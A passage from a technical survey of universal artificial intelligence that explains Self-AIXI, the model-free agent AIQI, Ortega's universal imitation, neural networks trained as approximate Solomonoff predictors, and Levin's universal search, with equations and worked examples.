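where Q is the total reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's equation has a maximum at every future step, while this one has a maximum only at the present step.

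Suppose each round of a game has up to two moves. The agent can stop for 0.4 points, or go on and pull one of two levers. It correctly predicts that one lever gives 1 point and the other gives 0. AIXI goes on, because its plan includes pulling the better lever. Self-AIXI instead uses ζ to predict its second move. If ζ starts by giving each lever a probability of one half, the expected value of going on is 0.5 points, so the agent still goes on. It then compares 1 with 0 and pulls the better lever. If ζ learns by counting, as a context tree does, it gives this choice a probability of 95% after nine rounds, and the expected value of going on rises to 0.95. The agent acts a little better than ζ predicted, and ζ then gives the better lever a higher probability.

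This saves computation because the agent no longer has to find the best action at every point of every imagined future. It can sample futures from its two mixtures and average their total rewards. If these lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 samples give a standard error of at most 0.005, however far ahead the agent looks. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

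Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's. In every environment μ on the agent's list,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big]\;\to\;0$$

as t grows. V* is the value of AIXI's policy and V<sup>S</sup> the value of Self-AIXI's, both calculated from the current beliefs ξ, and the expectation covers the histories that Self-AIXI produces. So Self-AIXI ends up about as good as AIXI by AIXI's own standard. It also inherits AIXI's dependence on the prior and its tendency to stop exploring.

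The proof has two steps. First, as ζ learns to predict the agent, the agent can no longer do much better than predicted, so the gain from changing any single action shrinks towards zero. Second, a policy that gains little from any single change is close to optimal, because the small gains add up to a limited total. If each time step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, and no single change gains more than 0.001, the policy is within about 0.01 of the best. But the second step requires the gains to be small in every situation, including those the agent never enters.

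### Sink or swim

Catt and colleagues dealt with those situations by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that if the agent took an action it normally avoids, it would then be not much further from optimal than it is on the path it follows. They conjectured that this holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. He gives a counterexample by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

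If crossing is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0, AIXI jumps in because it plans to swim. But if ζ gives swimming only a 50% chance, Self-AIXI values the jump at 0.5 and stays on the island. It would swim if it jumped, since swimming would then be worth 1 and drowning 0. Because it never jumps, it never gets the evidence that would correct ζ.

An agent is sometimes right to doubt that it will carry out its plans. Wyeth also describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there. An agent that assumed it would carry out its plans would jump off the island, but it would also walk into the radiation. Wyeth tried to replace the disputed assumption with a clearer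 one, that the agent is nearly certain it will go on choosing actions as it does now. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may still underestimate actions it does not take.

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, repairs the convergence result by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. If 1% of its actions are random and it always has two to choose from, it jumps about once in 200 opportunities. It then nearly always swims, and ζ learns from this. About one jump in 200 ends in drowning because the agent randomly sinks instead. The repaired agent is guaranteed to eventually be near-optimal in the true environment, and AIXI has no such guarantee.

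Both versions of the theorem also require ζ to give some weight to the policy that Self-AIXI follows. This requirement is circular, because that policy depends on ζ. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class of policies that meets the condition, though later work found one using a device called a reflective oracle.

Catt and colleagues tested the idea on five of the small problems that Veness and colleagues had used. They changed MC-AIXI-CTW, which simulates random actions when it looks ahead, to simulate the actions that a second set of context trees predicted. After 10,000 steps with 500 sampled futures per action, this raised the average reward from −1.0 to 1.08 in the cheese maze, from −0.29 to 0.5 in Tiger, and from 0 to 0.24 in the 4 × 4 grid. It made no significant difference in Kuhn poker or rock-paper-scissors. They ran each agent only once per problem, so luck may account for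 part of the gains. Both agents kept the full tree search, so the experiment doesn't test whether self-prediction can replace tree search.

### AIQI: predicting the return

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning it learns how good actions are without learning to predict their effects. Until AIQI, every agent proven optimal in general environments had used a model, and researchers had repeatedly listed finding a model-free one as an open problem.

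AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps:

$$R=(1-\gamma)\big(r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}\,r_{t+H-1}\big)$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the return in the same range. AIQI rounds the return down to one of M levels. With ten levels, for example, 0.637 becomes 0.6. The rounded return is a symbol from a finite alphabet, so a Bayesian mixture can predict it just as it would predict the next symbol of any other sequence.

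A step's return can't be calculated until later rewards arrive. Suppose that H is 3 and the agent is about to act at step 10. The return for step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, and two of these don't exist yet. The latest return the agent can calculate is the one for step 7. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the history only once every N steps, where N is at least H. If N is also 3, the history at step 10 contains returns just after the actions at steps 1, 4 and 7, and the predictor predicts the return that follows the action at step 10. At step 11, AIQI switches to another predictor, whose history contains the returns for steps 2, 5 and 8. AIQI needs N predictors in total.

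For each possible action, the predictor assigns a probability to every level of return, and AIQI uses these probabilities to compute the action's expected return. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. AIQI never simulates the future, but the returns in its history depend partly on the actions it took afterward, so as its later choices improve, the predicted returns of its earlier choices improve too.

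Kim and Lee proved that, for any tolerance ε, AIQI can be set up so that its value ends up within ε of the best achievable, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps, a return inserted every 104 steps, and no more than one random action in a thousand. It gives no bound on how long the agent takes to get within ε.

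AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can stop exploring too early. AIQI never stops exploring, so like other agents that keep exploring, it risks taking an action it can't recover from. If one of its two available actions is fatal and it chooses at random on one step in a thousand, it survives for about 2,000 steps on average.

The guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each of AIQI's predictors must give positive weight to the true probabilities of the returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's future actions, which in turn depend on the predictors. AIXI avoids this circularity because it calculates its future actions rather than predicting them. Reflective oracles solve the problem for AIQI, as they do for Self-AIXI.

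### What AIQI gives up

AIQI can draw the wrong lesson from another player's experience. Kim and Lee prove this with an example, simplified here. Each round has two moves. Pushing twice earns a reward of 1, pushing once and then waiting earns 0, and any round that starts with waiting earns 0.3. AIQI receives a long record of another player, who follows a first push with a second only 15% of the time. Rounds that start with a push earn 0.15 on average in this record, so AIQI concludes that it should start by waiting. AIXI would learn from the same record that pushing twice earns 1.

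AIQI is not self-optimising. Some policy does as well as possible after any such record, which guarantees that AIXI will too, but not that AIQI will. The problem disappears once AIQI chooses its own actions. When it randomly starts with a push, it pushes again because that clearly gives a higher return than waiting. It then learns from its own returns that a first push is worth 1.

AIQI also learns less from each step because it has no model. Its predictors take observations as input, but they update the weights of their hypotheses only when they receive a return. Like any agent that learns from rewards alone, AIQI has to learn every rule from them. If returns have 1,000 levels, each carries at most about 10 bits of information, and each predictor receives one only every 104 steps, so learning a million-bit rule would take more than 10 million steps.

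Despite these drawbacks, AIQI outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW in small games. Kim and Lee gave both agents context trees of the same depth and ran each eight times on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. AIQI did better for the same computing time mainly because it made decisions faster. Its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW.

The comparison favoured AIQI in some ways. To save time, Kim and Lee cut the number of futures that MC-AIXI-CTW sampled in the grid to 40 per action. Under their settings, MC-AIXI-CTW also chose actions at random about 95% of the time at the end of its learning period in rock-paper-scissors, and about 60% of the time in the other two games. They point out that it can play optimally with far more computing power. AIQI's settings did not meet the conditions of its theorem, because Kim and Lee inserted returns every H steps without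 the extra gap that the proof needs.

### Universal imitation

Self-AIXI and AIQI both need a reward signal. Ortega (2026) argues in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* that an agent can do without one. People learn how to apologise or merge into traffic largely from what others do and say, and often nobody scores their attempts.

His agent applies Solomonoff's mixture to whole histories. Each hypothesis is a program that generates both the actions and the observations, with no division into policy and environment. The agent acts by sampling from the mixture's prediction of the next action, which is equivalent to picking one program at random, according to the current probabilities, and taking the action that program generates next.

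The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence about which program is right. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and two programs are equally likely. In one, the prize is on the left and the player opens the left box. In the other, the prize is on the right and the player opens the right box. Both describe an expert who knows where the prize is, so if the agent watches the expert open the left box, it should conclude that the prize is there. But suppose the agent has to open a box itself, and it picks the left box by choosing a program at random. If it updated on this action as it did on the expert's, it would become certain that the prize is on the left before looking inside, and it would be wrong half the time.

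The same mistake can also give an agent habits it has no reason to form. Ortega considers two programs that agree about how the world responds and differ only in which actions they favour. Suppose one chooses A 90% of the time and the other chooses B 90% of the time. If the agent chooses A twice and counts this as evidence, the probability it assigns to the first program rises from 50% to almost 99%, although the agent has learned nothing about whether A is any good.

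Ortega's rule is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which means that the agent takes them as given and updates only on what follows. The weight of program p after t steps is

$$w(p\mid \text{history})\;\propto\;w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid \text{earlier history},a_k)$$

where ν<sub>p</sub> is the probability that p gives to observation o<sub>k</sub> after action a<sub>k</sub>. There is one factor for each observation and none for the actions. In the example of the boxes, the programs keep equal weights until the agent looks inside.

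Self-AIXI learns from its own actions, but it avoids this problem by keeping its beliefs about policies separate from its beliefs about environments. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and observations change only the weights of environments. It also takes the action with the highest expected reward instead of sampling from its predictions of its own actions, so it doesn't repeat an action merely because it took that action before.

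### When one's own action is evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the opposite view for agents that meet others like themselves. Suppose two identical copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent treats its choice as an intervention, defecting is better by 1 or 2 points whatever the other copy does. If it treats its choice as evidence that the other copy will choose the same, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. With these payoffs, such an agent expects more from cooperating whenever it puts the chance of a matching choice above 5/7.

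Philosophers call the first way of reasoning causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. The box example does not refute the evidential view, because an agent with an accurate model of itself would know that it picked a box at random and would infer nothing from its choice. The false certainty arises because both programs treat the agent as if it had the expert's knowledge. Ortega's rule protects an agent with a poor model of itself, but it ignores real connections between the agent's choices and those of similar agents. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, whether Self-AIXI reasons causally or evidentially depends on how one defines its action values.

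### Learning what to do from others

If Ortega's agent does not treat its own actions as evidence, it has to learn what to do from other people's actions, which it receives as observations. Suppose it sees a list of questions with answers and must supply the last answer. One program predicts that all the answers follow a certain rule. Another predicts that answers follow the rule when someone else writes them but are nonsense when the agent does. Both programs fit everything the agent has seen, so it has no reason to prefer the first, except perhaps that it is shorter.

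Ortega removes this problem by letting a coin flip decide, at each blank, whether the world or the agent fills it in. The agent has to form its prediction without knowing which it will be, so it uses the same rule in both cases. The target is the answer that the world would have written if the coin had fallen the other way. Ortega proved that

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{target}_t\,\|\,\text{agent}_t)\big]\;\le\;r\,C$$

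Here D<sub>KL</sub> is the relative entropy between the target's probabilities and the agent's, and C is the natural logarithm of 1 over the prior weight of the program that generates the world. The factor r is the highest odds that the agent has to fill in a blank. If the world's program is 100 bits long and a fair coin decides whether the agent fills in each blank, the bound is about 69. If every question also has one definite answer, the agent's expected number of wrong answers is at most this bound, even over infinitely many questions. If the agent has to fill in nine blanks out of ten, the bound rises to about 624, because the agent sees fewer answers for each one it must give.

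The proof extends Solomonoff's, which limits the agent's total error on the blanks that the world fills in. Because the coin flip does not depend on the hidden answer, the blanks the agent must fill in are no harder on average than the world's, so the same limit applies to them after adjusting for the odds. The argument fails if the world reveals only the easy answers, or if some cue lets the agent know in advance that it will have to answer.

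New questions can keep appearing forever, so to make only finitely many mistakes the agent has to learn the rule instead of memorising a list. The rule can also vary with the kind of question, and Ortega uses this to support his claim that reward maximisation is one pattern among many. Some questions might describe a small decision problem with rewards, and the answer would be the best strategy. Others might ask for a reply that follows a set of written rules, or for a suitable apology. The agent would learn to maximise reward in the decision problems without having reward as its own goal.

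This shows that an imitator can learn to maximise if something in the world already computes the best strategies and writes them down as examples. Ortega states that his results guarantee neither optimal reward nor safety. His agent is also incomputable. He cites Legg's result that any program guaranteed to succeed on all sources of up to n bits must itself be on the order of n bits long, so a more capable computable imitator must be larger.

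### What each agent needs

| | Self-AIXI | AIQI | Universal imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Its own actions and the world's responses | The return after each action | Whole histories, including actions |
| Reward | Required | Required | Optional |
| Demonstrations | Not required | Not required | Required, at randomly chosen blanks |
| Random exploration | None originally; some in the repaired version | At a fixed rate, forever | Not required beyond sampling |
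| Guarantee | Value approaches AIXI's | Value ends up within ε of the best | Limited total divergence from the target |

Which of these is easiest to supply depends on the task. AIQI's requirements are easy to meet in a game that restarts, because scores are easy to obtain and exploration is harmless. Good manners are hard to score but easy to demonstrate. Imitation also avoids the deliberate random actions that would eventually lead AIQI into a trap, although Ortega's theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent won't copy a dangerous demonstration. An imitator may still need some kind of experiment, since programs that fit everything it has seen can prescribe different next actions.

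### Can an imitator exceed what it imitates?

In Ortega's theorem, success means closeness to the target, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to do better than the target. If demonstrators answer 10% of questions wrongly at random, an agent that samples from an accurate prediction will also get about 10% wrong. It could beat them by always giving the most likely answer instead of sampling. That answer would nearly always be right if the errors are scattered.

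An imitator can also outperform its demonstrators for a while by generalising. Suppose the demonstrators solve mazes of up to ten rooms, and the shortest program that fits their answers solves mazes of any size. The agent may then solve a 50-room maze that they could not. But if it later sees the demonstrators fail at large mazes, it will learn to imitate those failures too.

Self-AIXI's self-model ζ learns to imitate the agent using only the agent's own actions. In the game with two levers, an agent that sampled its actions from ζ would have no reason to prefer the lever that gives a reward of 1. Self-AIXI learns to pull that lever every time simply by comparing the expected rewards before each action, and ζ then learns from the better choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a similar combination in current practice. Developers first train a model to predict human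 data, then use reinforcement learning to take it beyond imitation, with large gains in mathematics and programming. In those fields a computer can often check an answer that no human has demonstrated.

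## Neural networks trained as universal predictors

A neural network that learns to predict many kinds of sequence can make nearly the same forecasts as a Bayesian mixture, although it has no list of hypotheses and never applies Bayes' rule explicitly. Researchers call this amortised prediction, because the network does most of the computing during training and each later forecast needs little computation. If random programs generate the training sequences, the mixture it learns to match is a limited version of Solomonoff's. Researchers dispute whether language models, which learn from human text instead, also approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

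### How a network learns to update

Legg's three coins show why this works. Suppose someone picks one of the coins at random (two heads, two tails, or one of each), records a long sequence of flips, and repeats the whole process millions of times. A network reads each sequence one flip at a time and predicts the next flip. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its log loss. On average, 33 of every 34 sequences that begin with four heads continue with a fifth. The network therefore gets the lowest loss by giving heads a probability of 33/34 at that point, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule.

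After training, the parameters stay fixed. The network adapts to a new sequence only through its context, the part of the sequence it has already read.

The same argument applies to any collection of sources. Let ξ be the mixture that picks each source with some probability and lets it generate a sequence, and let ρ(x) be the probability that the network gives to sequence x. As Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, explain, the average log loss splits into two parts:

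$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2 \rho(x)\big]=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, a loss that no predictor can avoid. The other term is the relative entropy between the mixture and the network, which is zero only if they give the same probabilities. A network that reaches the minimum therefore makes the same predictions as the mixture after every possible context.

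### Random programs as training data

To train a neural network to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, one can run random coin flips as a program on a universal machine, record the output, and repeat. The fraction of outputs that begin with x estimates M(x), because the universal prior defines M(x) as the probability that a random program's output begins with x. Running random programs is easy, and it avoids searching for programs that could have produced a given sequence. The network is given only the outputs and must learn to predict them without access to the programs.

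In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. The method limits program length, computing steps and output length, because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without printing anything, and outputs can be endless. Each choice of limits gives a computable prior, and these priors approach M as the limits grow.

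Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a prior can favour some programs and still be universal, as long as every program keeps a positive probability and a few technical conditions hold. In their programming language, favouring some programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. But they showed that this is equivalent to switching to another universal machine, so choosing the training data amounts to choosing the machine.

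*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* points out that the ideal way to learn from such data would be to start with a prior over the possible machines, since the machine that produced it is unknown. This ideal is as incomputable as Solomonoff's predictor. The paper also reports Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of that predictor's optimality properties. For example, Putnam's argument against computable predictors applies to every trained network.

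### The 2024 experiments

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward: a plain version, one with an added stack, one with an added tape, and the LSTM, which has a more stable memory. The fifth was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each training run used 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

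The main measure was regret, the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows the true source. The networks learned from three kinds of data, with these results on new sequences of the same length:

| Source of the data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees | Context tree weighting, the best possible predictor for this data | The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
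| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | A loose upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor | Every network beat the limit, and larger networks did better |

The result for context trees is the strongest evidence, because the ideal forecasts are known exactly. The Transformer's forecasts were almost identical to them, which suggests that it had learned to average over many trees as a Bayesian would.

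Nobody can compute the ideal forecasts for the output of random programs, so the networks' loss was compared with a limit instead. That limit is the loss of a predictor that gives weight only to the program that produced the sequence. The networks beat it, but Solomonoff's predictor also gives weight to every other program with the same output, so its loss may be much lower. A network must beat the limit to match Solomonoff's predictor, but one that beats it may still predict much worse.

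Grau-Moya and colleagues also took networks trained on random programs and tested them on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs to the context trees. Accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was only slightly better than random guessing, though the paper's introduction calls the transfer successful. The networks had learned something reusable from random programs, but they were far from having learned arithmetic.

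The clearest failure came when the test sequences had 1,024 symbols instead of 256. The Transformers did badly, and the LSTMs did best. Solomonoff's predictor has no such length limit, because a program that explains the first 256 symbols also predicts the rest.

A network's size also limits which programs it can imitate. The random programs ran for up to 1,000 steps. A network that simulated them step by step would need about one layer for each step, and enough width to follow many programs at once. Transformers seem to find shortcuts that need fewer layers, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can compute for more steps.

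### When training is imperfect

Real networks only come close to the mixture. Li and Teng worked out how much of Solomonoff's convergence bound survives. They measure the shortfall by η, the number of bits by which the network's average loss on a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's. If a source μ makes up a share w of the training mixture, then

$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\Big)$$

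where S is the total expected squared error on that source, added up over all steps and symbols. The factor in front is about 1.1. Suppose a source has a share of 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. The mixture's own total error on it is at most about 14. If η is just 0.01 bits, the network's bound is about 11,500.

A network can be this bad. Suppose the mixture gives a particular opening of 20 symbols a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>, and a network agrees with the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it gives 50:50 forecasts for the next 10,000 symbols. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit of loss, and only about one training sequence in a million begins this way, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. But anyone whose data begin this way gets 10,000 useless forecasts. Li and Teng proved that, for the universal mixture, the error can grow in proportion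 to η × 2<sup>K</sup> for infinitely many sources, where K is the source's complexity, while the bound for the perfect predictor grows only in proportion to K.

The average extra error is much smaller than the worst case. If the test sources appear in the same proportions as the training sources, it is at most about 0.7η, or 0.007 in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why models with strong average scores can perform poorly on rare tasks. A low loss does not rule out the worst case, but that does not mean training usually produces it.

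A network that loses 0.01 bits per symbol has an η of about 2.6 over 256 symbols. For any source with a share below about 1 in 250, the bounds then exceed the largest error possible in 256 steps, so they guarantee nothing. Real shortfalls are larger than 0.01 bits per symbol.

One remedy is to change the proportions of the training data. If developers give a family of tasks a share λ of the data, the η/w term in the bound becomes η/λ for the average task in the family, however rare the family was before. Raising its share from one in a million to one in ten makes that term 100,000 times smaller. Li and Teng use the same reasoning to support mixing some of the original data into later training, so that a model keeps its old skills while it learns new ones.

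Imperfect training also makes the choice of universal machine matter more. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, training a network on one and testing it on the other may multiply its η by up to 4<sup>c</sup>. A 10-bit difference would hardly affect a perfect predictor, but it could multiply the network's η by up to about a million.

A network also learns from a limited number of sequences, which introduces error. Li and Teng proved that this error shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest sequence. If every 256-bit sequence is possible, their guarantee has no effect until the network has trained on more than 10<sup>150</sup> sequences. Grau-Moya's networks did well after 64 million, so they must have generalised in a way this theorem does not explain.

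### What the training data cannot supply

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that training data cannot fully explain why a network predicts new sequences well. By their No Free Lunch argument, a network could fit all its training sequences and still make arbitrary predictions about new ones, even if random programs produced the training data. If it does predict new sequences well, the network and its training procedure must have been biased towards suitable patterns from the start.

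Histograms can approximate any function, so that ability alone can't explain why neural networks work, though it is a common explanation. Ebtekar and colleagues find more support for networks as universal predictors in a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues. If one keeps choosing a wide network's parameters at random until the network fits the data, it is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs in some ways, but no one yet knows whether this bias extends to all short programs, or what it implies for how people actually train networks.

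They also propose a different defence of the preference for short programs, which is that short programs are accessible, meaning that we could actually find and use them. This doesn't require them to be simple in any absolute sense. Which programs are accessible depends on what we already have. For example, a program that prints *Hamlet* on a bare machine has to contain the play in some form, but on a computer with internet access, a one-line download command is enough.

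To formalise this, they give the universal machine a second input tape, called an oracle, that holds all the information available to the learner. Let q be the contents of that tape, M<sup>q</sup> the version of Solomonoff's predictor that can read it, and p the program of any rival predictor. On any data x, the predictors' total log losses L satisfy

$$L(M^{q},x)-L(p,x)\;\le\;I^{q}(p:x)+\text{constant}$$

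Here I<sup>q</sup>(p : x) is the information about x that p contains and q lacks. In the earlier example, if the weather service's software is available online, this cuts the largest possible gap from 10 million bits to about the length of a download command. A rival with next year's weather written into its code would still predict much better. But Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can create such information, so nobody could write that rival today.

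This is a good answer to the worry about large constants, since the tape can contain interpreters for all the familiar programming languages. It guarantees only that no realistic rival will do much better, not that the forecasts will be accurate. It also compares realistic rivals with a predictor that has unlimited computing time, so it doesn't show how close any neural network comes to that predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that modern systems roughly approximate it is preliminary.

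### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

A language model minimises the same log loss as the network in the coin example, but its sources are the processes that produce human writing. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage because human text, unlike most output of random programs, matches the tasks people care about. They suggest that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, could be a sign that the model roughly approximates Solomonoff induction.

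Wan and Mei made a stronger claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim dispute it in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), and describe its central construction as follows. Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress a text x into a file whose length in bits is about the model's total log loss on x. The file, the model and a decoder together form a program that prints x. The total weight of all such programs cannot exceed M(x), which includes every program that prints x. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the programs and raises their total weight.

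The construction is sound, but a lower limit can rise without coming close to M(x). An ordinary file compressor also gives a lower limit, and a better compressor gives a higher one. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that the limit is close to M(x) when it interprets the model's next-word predictions.

Zenil and colleagues' theoretical argument is that log loss, the training objective, rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training data, whatever that distribution is, and gives no extra weight to shorter programs. In Grau-Moya's experiments, the extra weight on shorter programs came from the random programs. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network might learn something like Solomonoff induction, and they call Wan and Mei's construction complementary to their own result. The theoretical disagreement is therefore about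 what training guarantees, and is narrower than the titles suggest.

They also tested how well 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a weight of 1/10 can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, every model was more than 3.32 bits behind the rule on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

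Solomonoff's predictor might fail this test. The weight it gives to the counting rule depends on the length of the rule's program. If that program takes 50 bits, the predictor could fall up to about 50 bits behind, farther than the median model did. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have a limit above 3.32 bits.

A better test is whether the gap eventually stops growing, as it must for any mixture that gives the rule a positive weight. Over 256 digits, the gap levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits for the three best models and kept growing for three others. This is some evidence against those three, although their gaps might level off later. The results for the best models are hard to interpret because those models put the most probability on words and symbols other than the three digits, and the measurement discarded that probability.

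Another test checked whether any weighted mixture of 177,591 simple patterns, such as repeating blocks, could produce a model's predictions. In 80 of 91 cases, none could, and the other 11 were too noisy to tell. But Solomonoff's predictor would fail this test too, because it also gives weight to continuations that none of these patterns produce.

Larger models did not consistently behave more like a mixture that favours short programs. As models got larger, one family behaved more like such a mixture and another behaved less like it, and putting spaces between the digits changed both trends. The sample included none of the leading commercial systems. Zenil and colleagues consider Fable and Astra better candidates because, they say, these systems combine neural networks with symbolic computation.

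A separate experiment compared a small Transformer with methods that search a list of 11,250 patterns. Each method saw 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. The Transformer got 54% right, barely better than chance. A mixture that favoured patterns with short descriptions got 65%, and one that weighted all matching patterns equally got 75%. The other methods' list included the true pattern, so the experiment shows the value of having the right hypotheses. It does not test amortised prediction, because the Transformer had trained only on those 16 bits. It also doesn't support favouring short programs, since equal weights did better.

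### Pretraining plus planning

Genewein and colleagues combine amortised prediction with the work on Self-AIXI and AIQI, which showed that a universal agent can rely mostly on a predictor. Training on log loss could in principle produce that predictor. The suggested recipe is to pretrain a very large network on data from as many sources as possible, then add planning, for example by having the system search possible futures before it acts. On this view, companies that pretrain models on internet text and then turn them into agents are following AIXI's recipe with limited resources.

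The argument assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training can find the right parameters. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far the software around today's agents provides the planning AIXI requires, or how far reinforcement learning teaches models to plan internally. They list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models. More computing power alone would not be enough, because brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem and progress has depended on searching more efficiently. They also cite an estimate that the supply of high-quality text will run out later this decade.

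The weakness in continual learning matters because AIXI is a learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is between AIXI and a network together with its training procedure, with both scored over a whole lifetime. AIXI keeps learning from everything it has observed, while a network with fixed parameters learns only from what fits in its context.

Text is also mostly a record of what other people did, and Genewein and colleagues note that watching others may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. Ortega's example of the two boxes shows why. An agent can learn where the prize is from an expert's choice of box, but not from its own choice.

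Li and Teng's results also suggest that a planner can turn a rare error into a frequent one. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 plans. Its predictor correctly predicts that 999 of them would each earn 0.5 points, but it predicts 1 point for the last, which would actually earn 0. The average error is only 0.001 points, yet the agent chooses the bad plan every time. A low average loss is therefore weaker evidence of good performance for an agent that plans than for a system that only predicts. An agent that keeps learning could correct the error by trying the plan, if it survives the attempt.

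## Universal search, from Levin to language-model agents

A single wrong forecast can mislead an agent that plans with a learned predictor. This danger is avoided when a problem comes with a checker, a procedure that tests whether a proposed solution is correct. For example, a proof checker rejects a false proof, however promising it looked. If such a problem has a solution, an agent can eventually find it by trying every candidate, without learning anything, but this can take a very long time.

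In 1973 Leonid Levin described universal search, which is slower than the best program for a problem by at most a constant factor. This factor is usually enormous, and later researchers have tried to reduce it using proofs or learning.

### Levin's schedule

Levin's method runs all possible programs and checks whatever they print, instead of listing all possible answers. This helps when an answer is long but a short program can print it. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving 30 disks from one peg to another takes more than a billion moves, but a few lines of code can list them all.

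The programs have to take turns, because some of them never stop. Levin's schedule gives a program of ℓ bits a share of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets one step in 8 and a 10-bit program one step in 1,024. As long as no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1.

Suppose that program p solves the problem, is ℓ(p) bits long, and needs t<sub>p</sub> steps, including the time to check its answer. It gets one step out of every 2<sup>ℓ(p)</sup>, so the whole search takes at most about

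$$T \;\le\; 2^{\ell(p)}\,t_p$$

steps. A 40-bit solver that needs 1 millisecond could therefore take about 35 years to find. If its description were only 20 bits long, the search would take about 17 minutes.

The bound holds for every solver at once, so the shortest one doesn't always determine the time. If the shortest solver is 20 bits long and needs an hour, the search could take 120 years. But if there is also a 30-bit solver that needs a millisecond, the search will end within two weeks, and nobody has to know in advance which solver is better.

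The factor 2<sup>ℓ(p)</sup> does not depend on the size of the input. For example, to check a proposed splitting of a large number into primes, a checker only has to multiply them and test that they are prime. If a fast factoring program exists, universal search is already fast too, in the sense that its running time grows at the same rate. But the constant 2<sup>ℓ(p)</sup> may make it too slow to use on any number people care about.

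Sharing time this way also requires keeping every unfinished program in memory. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff describes a version that avoids this. It sets a time limit, runs each program for its share of that limit, and, if no answer passes the check, doubles the limit and starts over. Solomonoff puts the total time at no more than twice Levin's bound, but in the worst case it can be nearly four times the bound, because the search may just miss the solution in one round and reach it last in the next.

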